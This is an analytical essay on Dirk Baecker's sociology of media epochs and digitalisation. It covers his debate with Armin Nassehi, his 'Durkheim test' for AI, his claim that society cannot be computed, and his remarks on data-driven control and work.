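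Baecker uses this as a notation for distinctions that contain other distinctions, and rarely calculates with it. A university, for instance, separates knowledge from ignorance and then makes ignorance a topic of research, so the distinction reappears on one of its own sides. In *Form und Formen der Kommunikation* (2005), he applied the idea to communication. The engineer Claude Shannon had defined information in 1948 as a selection from a known set of possible messages, as when a telegraph clerk picks letters from an alphabet. In social life, nobody fixes the set in advance, so for Baecker communication includes settling what people are choosing from. A host who asks "Coffee or tea?" proposes a set, and a guest who answers "I really must be going" rejects it.

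Form is a more general concept than the difference between a system and its environment, Luhmann's usual starting point, because a system is only one of the things that a distinction can mark off. Luhmann had come to the same view by 1997, but Baecker went further. Luhmann had opened *Soziale Systeme* in 1984 with the assumption that there are systems, and Baecker dropped that assumption in his 2014 paper *Es gibt keine sozialen Systeme* ("There are no social systems"). In his view there are only sociological systems, meaning proposals that a scientific observer makes to a complex object and has to keep correcting. Someone who describes a hospital as a system chooses where to draw its boundary and is responsible for that choice.

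Baecker calls this a nuance but says it makes all the difference. He can cite Leibniz, Kant and Condillac as precedents for treating systems as tools of thought. It is unclear, however, why observers should be treated differently. If a system exists only as somebody's description, a critic can say the same of the observer, and Baecker has to take something as his starting point.

The paper also redefines other concepts. It uses "network" in the sense of Harrison White, whose work on markets Baecker had long known, to describe how people reckon with uncertainty and with one another. Culture becomes a kind of social memory. In a footnote introduced with "perhaps", Baecker considers treating every social contact as an event in which body, brain, consciousness and social environment all take part. Only the organism in its environment would then count as a system, and Luhmann's sociology would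 become a sociology of social environments. This would bring people much closer to the centre of the theory than Luhmann allowed.

### Does one medium make an epoch?

In his 2007 preface, Baecker raises several objections to his own theory. Photography, film, the telephone and television may matter as much as his four media, and speech may not be a medium of dissemination. A whole society may also be too varied to have one structure and one cultural form, and media theorists such as Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan may have been wiser to start from variety. Baecker defends his approach on practical grounds, saying that asking about surplus and cultural form helped him sort his material more sharply than he had expected. He admits to some historical carelessness, which he attributes to having to cover the four million years since speech presumably began, though most estimates of the age of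 speech are far lower.

Baecker argues that film and television turn communication into something to perceive. Viewers either fall under its spell or reject it wholesale, because pictures, unlike texts, are hard to say no to. He argues that the computer goes beyond this problem. But if pictures disable the criticism that printing made possible, they create a surplus that modern culture can't handle, which is his own test for a new epoch. His account of why the computer matters therefore doesn't explain why television didn't start a new epoch too.

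The dates are also a problem. Baecker puts the introduction of writing 3,000 years ago, which roughly fits the Greek alphabet, but people in Mesopotamia were writing more than 5,000 years ago. Printers in China and Korea had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, and no modern society of the European kind followed. The theory is hard to refute with such cases because it treats any medium that fails to transform a society as confined to marginal uses. To avoid circularity, Baecker would need to say in advance what makes a medium more than marginal.

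Other causes may also be stronger than media. In *Soziologie des Digitalen*, a volume that opens with an article by Baecker, Maasen and Passoth (2020) recall that sociologists used to answer questions about digital technology with questions of their own, such as whether globalisation and finance had shaped today's working conditions far more than computer-controlled machine tools.

Baecker's best defence is that the epochs overlap. People still speak and write, so they still need the older cultural forms, and conflicts arise when somebody applies one of these forms to problems it can't solve. He explains fundamentalism this way, as the demand that everything return to its proper place in a world that printing and computers have set in motion. The idea is attractive, but treating the epochs as layers weakens the claim that one medium defines a society, because Baecker then has to show which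 layer dominates.

### Networks or functional systems

Armin Nassehi, a Munich sociologist who also works with Luhmann's theory, poses the most direct challenge. In *Muster* ("Patterns"), Nassehi (2019) is wary of diagnosing a society by a single feature, and remarks that a "risk society" contains more than risks. His own thesis, as Lindemann (2020) summarises it in *Die Brutalität der Codes*, is that digitalisation solves a problem of functionally differentiated society in a way that suits that society. People in a society of ranks could see one another's position at a glance, but nobody in a modern society has a view of the whole. Couples, for example, believe they chose each other freely, and only counting thousands of marriages reveals how regularly people choose partners from certain groups. Statisticians were looking for such patterns long before computers existed, so for Nassehi the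 computer intensifies modernity rather than ending it.

Heilmann (2020), in a review of *Muster*, also criticizes this, arguing that a definition that covers both counting by hand and self-learning algorithms misses the difference between them. Nassehi also argues that computers suit modern society because its systems already work with two values, such as paying or not paying. Heilmann replies that payments may produce countable data, but loving or not loving doesn't. The second objection is more serious, because Nassehi relies on the likeness between computers and social systems to explain why digital technology fits modern society so well.

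Baecker reviewed *Muster* in 2019, under the title *Auf dem Weg zu einer Theorie der digitalen Gesellschaft* ("Towards a theory of digital society"), and Heilmann calls this the only theoretical engagement with the book up to then. Baecker's later paper on form and medium in effect replies to Nassehi. It adopts a definition of digitalisation from Luhmann that is even wider than Nassehi's, under which any system digitises when it turns contrasts in its environment into yes or no. Digitalisation in this sense is older than modernity, so it can't mark the new epoch. Baecker argues that the new element is speed. Electronic media connect everything instantly, so the next society keeps switching between its forms, whereas modern society kept criticising them. This concedes a good deal to Nassehi, but the two still disagree about whether faster switching makes a different society.

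Scheffer (2020), in *Mustern oder netzwerken?*, compares the two books and traces the disagreement partly to emphasis. Nassehi studies what society learns about itself from data, while Baecker studies the ties that people form and drop online across the boundaries of the functional systems. Scheffer also reports Nassehi's suspicion that talk of fluid, project-like relations too closely echoes the way society likes to describe itself. Scheffer thinks only research can show whether networks go beyond the codes of the functional systems or merely follow them, and he recommends close studies of parliaments, courts, laboratories, firms and families.

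Such studies could count against Baecker. If patients, a start-up and a hospital campaign online for a new drug, they form a network across several systems. But if judges and scientists each still ask only their own question about the drug, the network adds to the functional systems without displacing them. To show displacement, researchers would have to find cases where connections decide the outcome, such as scientists accepting a claim because of who is linked to it. Scheffer mentions Karin Knorr Cetina's research on financial traders, who act together around the world through what they see on their screens. That is a new kind of relation, but the traders are still buying and selling, so the case fits Nassehi's view at least as well.

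The 2014 paper makes a clear verdict less likely, because if functional systems are only sociologists' proposals, networks can't literally replace them. The question is then which description explains more.

One of Baecker's 2007 predictions is easier to check. He expected innovative firms to turn from business economics to social psychology for guidance, and to learn from aircraft carriers, nuclear power stations and intensive-care units, where staff have to stay alert to the unexpected. Boards still start and stop projects on the basis of cost and return. Baecker himself described cost and return as the most effective argument in any organisation.

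## Computers and artificial intelligence, 1995 to 2026

Baecker was writing about artificial intelligence twelve years before *Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft*. In 1995 he contributed the essay "Über Verteilung und Funktion der Intelligenz im System" ("On the distribution and function of intelligence in the system") to a volume on sociology and AI edited by the sociologist Werner Rammert. He also lists an English conference paper from 1994, "The Intelligence of Ignorance in Self-Referential Systems".

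The two titles point to the thesis that intelligence belongs to a whole system, not to any one mind or program in it, and that it depends partly on how the system handles what it doesn't know. For example, a purchasing clerk can order the right screws without understanding the engine, as long as she knows whom to ask. Computer scientists were then working on "distributed AI", in which several simple programs together solve a problem that none could solve alone. In 2002 Baecker reprinted the essay in a collection that also includes "What do the robots want?".

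In *Who Qualifies for Communication?* (2011), Baecker suggested that the next society might be the one in which artificial intelligences begin to take part in communication. He called the belief that only humans qualify one of modern society's most cherished ideas, and recalled that people had first had to exclude spirits, gods, devils, animals and plants. Societies differ in whom they accept as partners in communication, and an accepted partner need not understand anything. For example, a village that prays for rain and takes a storm for the answer is treating the storm as a partner.

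### Counting to four

Baecker's *Intelligenz, künstlich und komplex* (2019) collects five essays, including pieces on games and on intuition. The lead essay is about AI "in context", and what seems to be another version of it appears in *(Un)ergründlich*, a collection on AI from Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT. Baecker argues that AI is a distinct kind of intelligence, not a copy of human intelligence that gradually catches up with the original and then overtakes it. What people call human intelligence is already an interplay of three kinds: neural, mental and social. In a salary negotiation, an employee's pulse races, she remembers her plan, and both sides understand from the silence that somebody has asked for too much. AI adds a fourth kind, and Baecker holds that none of the four can be reduced to another. The version in *(Un)ergründlich* is therefore titled "We don't only count to one".

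He supports this with a puzzle about prediction. Suppose 10,000 commuters each independently have an even chance of taking the eight o'clock train. Nobody can predict what any one of them will do, but on about 95 days in 100 the number of passengers will be between 4,900 and 5,100. The total is this predictable even though more people means more possible combinations. Baecker argues that the events order themselves because they happen within systems, and that the algorithm doesn't limit the possibilities. Offices open at nine, for example, and children are due at school at half past eight.

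Independence and a stable probability are enough to explain the narrow range, but they don't explain why the probability is stable. Office hours help explain that. Baecker's answer explains where regular data come from better than it explains why large numbers are predictable.

He also uses it against Chris Anderson's 2008 claim that enough data make theory superfluous. According to Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT's version of the essay, prediction programs already contain a theory of behaviour, namely that people act according to their surroundings, past and goals. Baecker doesn't think this turns a person into a rat in a maze, because someone who knows what her surroundings offer can also decide to leave them.

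Predictions then change what they predict. If an app warns that the eight o'clock train will be full, some commuters will take the next one, and tomorrow's data will include their reaction to the forecast. In this essay, Baecker uses "digitalisation" only for this feedback loop.

### The line through the title

*Digitalisierung* (2026) is a short book of ten chapters, with notes filling more than a quarter of its 157 pages. A thick black line runs through the title word. Suhrkamp explains that the line is society, which gets in the way of digitalisation and is "visible, but not legible". In the preface, Baecker explains the line by calling digitalisation an analogue phenomenon. He also wants to get close to the technology and its rhetoric while keeping his distance from both, an aim that the crossed-out but still readable title suits well.

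"Analogue" here means continuous and tied to its surroundings, while digital data consist of separate values. For example, a patient tells a nurse that her pain is bad at night, especially since her husband died, and the nurse records it as a 6 out of 10. The hospital can now compare the 6 with yesterday's 7 and with other patients' scores, but it has lost what Baecker calls the neighbourhood, the circumstances that made this pain different from other pain. Somebody then has to use the number to make a decision about this particular patient. Baecker therefore distinguishes the device, which only calculates, from the digital medium, which connects the calculation with a subject and a use.

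On this view, digitalisation depends on society but also works against it. It needs people to supply data and use the results, but it ignores distinctions they rely on. As Baecker puts it, all data are equal before the computer, whether they come from politics, business, science or religion. A health insurer could set a customer's price by combining data on their shopping, friendships and church attendance, which modern people have learned to keep separate.

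The first half of the claim is well argued, since a number that nobody interprets has no social effect. The second half is less clear, because the insurer is as much a part of society as the customer. Baecker partly allows for this when he says that society both digitalises and is digitalised. "Against society" then seems to mean against its established institutions and habits.

Baecker finds such a change in how people present themselves. Modern individuals needed an identity to remain recognisable as they moved between the roles of voter, customer and lover. Following the philosophers Hans-Georg Moeller and Paul D'Ambrosio, he argues that people online need a profile instead. They have to be similar enough to others to be compared with them, while still being distinct. Their wish to be identifiable also helps those who want to identify them.

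### Four kinds of system

Baecker distinguishes organic, psychic, social and technical systems to describe what happens between people and computers. Luhmann had already placed machines alongside organisms, minds and social systems in 1984, but he spent most of his career on social systems.

For example, a student might use a chatbot late at night to finish an essay. Her body is tired, and her mind keeps returning to an argument with a friend. The essay is due on Monday for a seminar, which is a social system. The chatbot, a technical system, calculates which words are likely to come next. Body, mind, seminar and chatbot each run at their own speed, and none can simply take over another's work, so more computing power won't make her less tired.

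In his Leipzig keynote, Baecker called the resulting problem the synchronisation of diachronic systems, meaning systems that each have their own time. He calls a formal description of how they stay synchronised a "calculus of the situation".

The preface introduces the four-way distinction with the words "it helps", which is about as much as Baecker claims for it. If the student hands in an invented quotation, a teacher can use it to ask whether she was too tired to check, believed the machine, or belonged to a seminar where nobody looks at sources. The distinction separates possible causes but does not show which mattered most.

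### An alien intelligence

Baecker thinks that people have misled themselves by measuring computers against human intelligence. His first reason is that machines can copy supposedly human abilities, such as intuition or hesitation, as soon as somebody formulates them precisely enough. He also argues that people, too, rely on statistical prediction, to which machines are allegedly limited. The brain constantly predicts what it will perceive, and nobody could hold a conversation without expecting some replies more than others. Finally, he argues that human intelligence divides into several kinds when compared with a machine's, and he lists imagination, emotion, the ability to judge a social situation, and even the heart, the stomach and the fingertips.

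Baecker concludes that neural networks learn in a way that matches no known form of intelligence. He writes that people have since spoken of an "alien intelligence" instead of an artificial one. This exaggerates how widely the new term is used, since he himself still used "artificial intelligence" in the subtitle of his keynote that year.

His reasons support a weaker conclusion, that there is no single human standard against which to measure a machine. But if brains and machines both work by prediction, they are alike in that respect. The point about precise formulation also fits older programs better than language models, which learned the rules of irony from examples without anyone writing them down. This way of learning may be a better argument for calling them alien.

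Baecker goes much further when he predicts a new, "ecological" enlightenment. The old one made humans the only observers of their world. In the new one, he writes, people discover that animals, plants, lakes, rivers, cities and even winds also observe and have their own intelligence. Plenty of research supports the claim about animals, but the claim about winds is an assertion. It works only if "observing" means little more than responding to differences, which a thermostat also does.

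### The Durkheim test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't tell which is which. Baecker wants to replace this with a "Durkheim test", named after Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology. He credits the idea to the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who proposed it in 1989 in a volume on distributed AI. Baecker said in Leipzig that this test is about whether a machine is intelligent enough to fit into social communities.

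A system can pass one test and fail the other. A hospital's rota program would fail Turing's test because nobody would mistake it for a nurse, but it may fit well into a ward, and so pass Durkheim's, if it handles shift swaps and keeps a record of who worked last Christmas. A chatbot that writes exactly like the ward sister would pass Turing's test but fail Durkheim's if it promises the same free weekend to everybody who asks.

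Baecker has changed the wording of the test, and the result depends on the wording. In *Im physikalischen Register*, an essay on Matteo Pasquinelli's social history of AI, Baecker (2025) asked whether machines can prove useful in the work of a community, or "perhaps" take part in its communication, and judged that they had already passed. If usefulness is enough, a steam engine also passes. He added that the test also states the conditions under which people could develop AI at all, which makes it hard to see how a machine that people use could fail.

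*Digitalisierung* sets a higher standard, because it requires the machine to find its way cooperatively into social systems. None of these versions of the Durkheim test specifies a judge, a task or a pass mark, so it is more a new question than a test. The question is still a good one for anyone deciding whether to let a machine work in a team.

Luhmann suspected that giving machines consciousness might be easier than teaching them to communicate. Baecker takes up this idea and remarks that thinking fast doesn't enable anyone to join in open communication. His example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, which kept a conversation going by answering statements with questions. The example is outdated, because today's language models can introduce a subject, disagree, and return to something the user mentioned an hour earlier.

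Luhmann's own definition of communication poses a harder problem, because it requires someone to distinguish information from its utterance. Pasquinelli argues that AI doesn't yet separate a system from its environment or a figure from its background. Baecker sums this up by saying that AI calculates but doesn't distinguish. If so, a machine can't understand in Luhmann's sense, yet Baecker lets it pass a test of taking part in communication. He puts "take part" in inverted commas, but that doesn't resolve the difficulty. Elena Esposito, another sociologist who studied with Luhmann, avoids some of it by arguing that algorithms reproduce the ability to communicate without being intelligent.

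When the taz reviewed *Digitalisierung* on 25 August 2026, it summed up Baecker's position as the view that AIs are social actors and form a contradiction in the present. "Social actors" fits the Durkheim test, but it goes further than Baecker's preface, which assigns calculating to machines and imparting to communication. Under the headline "The human problem", the newspaper also reported his view that society is the problem of digitalisation. For a student of Luhmann those are two different problems, because in Luhmann's theory people are not parts of society.

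### Why society cannot be computed

Stochastics is the mathematics of chance, but Baecker thinks this description omits the decisive point, that chance limits itself in a stochastic process. He quotes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's formula for such a process, chance plus selection.

For example, a commuter might take the train with a probability of 80 per cent if she took it the day before, and 40 per cent if she drove. Three days after a train journey, the probability that she takes the train is about 69 per cent, and three days after a drive it is about 62 per cent. Both figures move towards two-thirds, so in the long run the first day makes no difference. Each choice is uncertain, but together the choices form a pattern. Language models also choose each word by chance from a range that the earlier words have narrowed.

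Baecker then says that only chance limits chance. The mathematics doesn't support this, because the limits in the example come from the 80 and 40 per cent figures, which a modeller has to estimate or assume. He could answer that the habits behind these figures grew out of earlier accidents, such as the commuter once finding a seat. That is plausible for habits, but it is a theory about how order arises, not a result in stochastics.

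Baecker describes data as chance events that have stopped for a moment. He writes a datum's difference from itself as ∂d, borrowing the sign mathematicians use for a small change in one quantity while others stay fixed. The 6 on the pain scale, for example, will mean something different beside tomorrow's 2 than it did beside yesterday's 7. In the preface, he uses the sign as a reminder of this, not to calculate anything.

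This leads to Baecker's claim that society can't be computed. He calls his calculus a demonstration of this, though not a proof. The best argument for the claim is the loop he described in his earlier essay, in which people react to predictions about themselves, so each calculation changes what has to be calculated next.

The loop alone doesn't make prediction impossible. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can come true even if people react to it. Suppose 80 per cent of commuters would take the eight o'clock train if they expected it to be empty, and this share falls by 6 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. A forecast of 60 per cent would be wrong, because only 44 per cent would then take the train, but a forecast of 50 per cent would be right. However, the forecaster needs to know how people react, and they may react differently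 once they realise that the forecast allows for their reaction.

Baecker also cites a figure that about 40 per cent of the variation in a person's behaviour can be predicted from their past behaviour and current contacts alone. He uses this to show how little people's behaviour matches their picture of themselves as wilful and self-aware. But it also means that a good deal of social life can be computed, which counts against a strict reading of his claim. The loop and the lost neighbourhood are still good reasons for the more modest claim that no calculation can be complete.

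### Control and work

Baecker's most direct public remark on the dangers of AI is the phrase "lab accident of AI", which he used on a slide in Leipzig. Under the heading "Automation?", he also listed opaque algorithms, learning data and unreliable machines. The question mark in the heading makes sense, since people normally automate a task so that a machine will do it the same way every time. He took the phrase from the sociologist Athanasios Karafillidis, who had published an essay that year on regulating AI as the containment of such an accident. The slides contain no proposal for a law or a supervisory body. Baecker has made no statement on record about catastrophic risk or about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

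Baecker's writing about control is mostly about the control of people through data. He argues that collecting data becomes surveillance when ratings, profiles or social credit systems feed the results back into people's behaviour. The prompts from these systems can be too small for people to notice. He compares people in digital media to the proverbial fish that doesn't know the water it swims in.

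On work, Baecker largely follows Pasquinelli, who traces AI back to the division of labour in factories. In 1832 the English inventor Charles Babbage described how a manufacturer could save money by breaking work into simple steps, with whoever divided the work staying at the top. Turing still imagined mathematicians above and young women typing in data below, and Pasquinelli sees a similar order today between programmers in rich countries and poorly paid workers in the Global South who prepare the data. Baecker concludes that AI has to raise productivity without endangering hierarchy more than society will tolerate. These aims conflict because a trainee who can produce in an hour the report that used to justify a department threatens the position of the department's head.

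Baecker expects hierarchy to survive while looking more and more like a "heterarchy", an order in which people and machines change places according to the task. He says that domination, inequality and injustice may well persist. His forecast is a conjecture, since he offers no evidence from workplaces. He also asks whether a machine that recognises patterns must be an instrument of surveillance, and leaves the question open.

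Baecker writes playfully about his own profession in his *Editorial* for an issue of *Soziologie* from 2023 or 2024. It begins in a university library, which reminds him of a computer's motherboard, with the readers as processors that turn texts into more texts. He wonders whether scholars are rather limited language models, and finds it touching that they, himself included, still believe they choose their own prompts. He then imagines "SozGPT", a chatbot limited to sociology. It would show researchers what is already known in their discipline and let them switch other disciplines on and off with a button. With the classics already read, the theories compared and the data collected, sociologists would be free to work only on commission.
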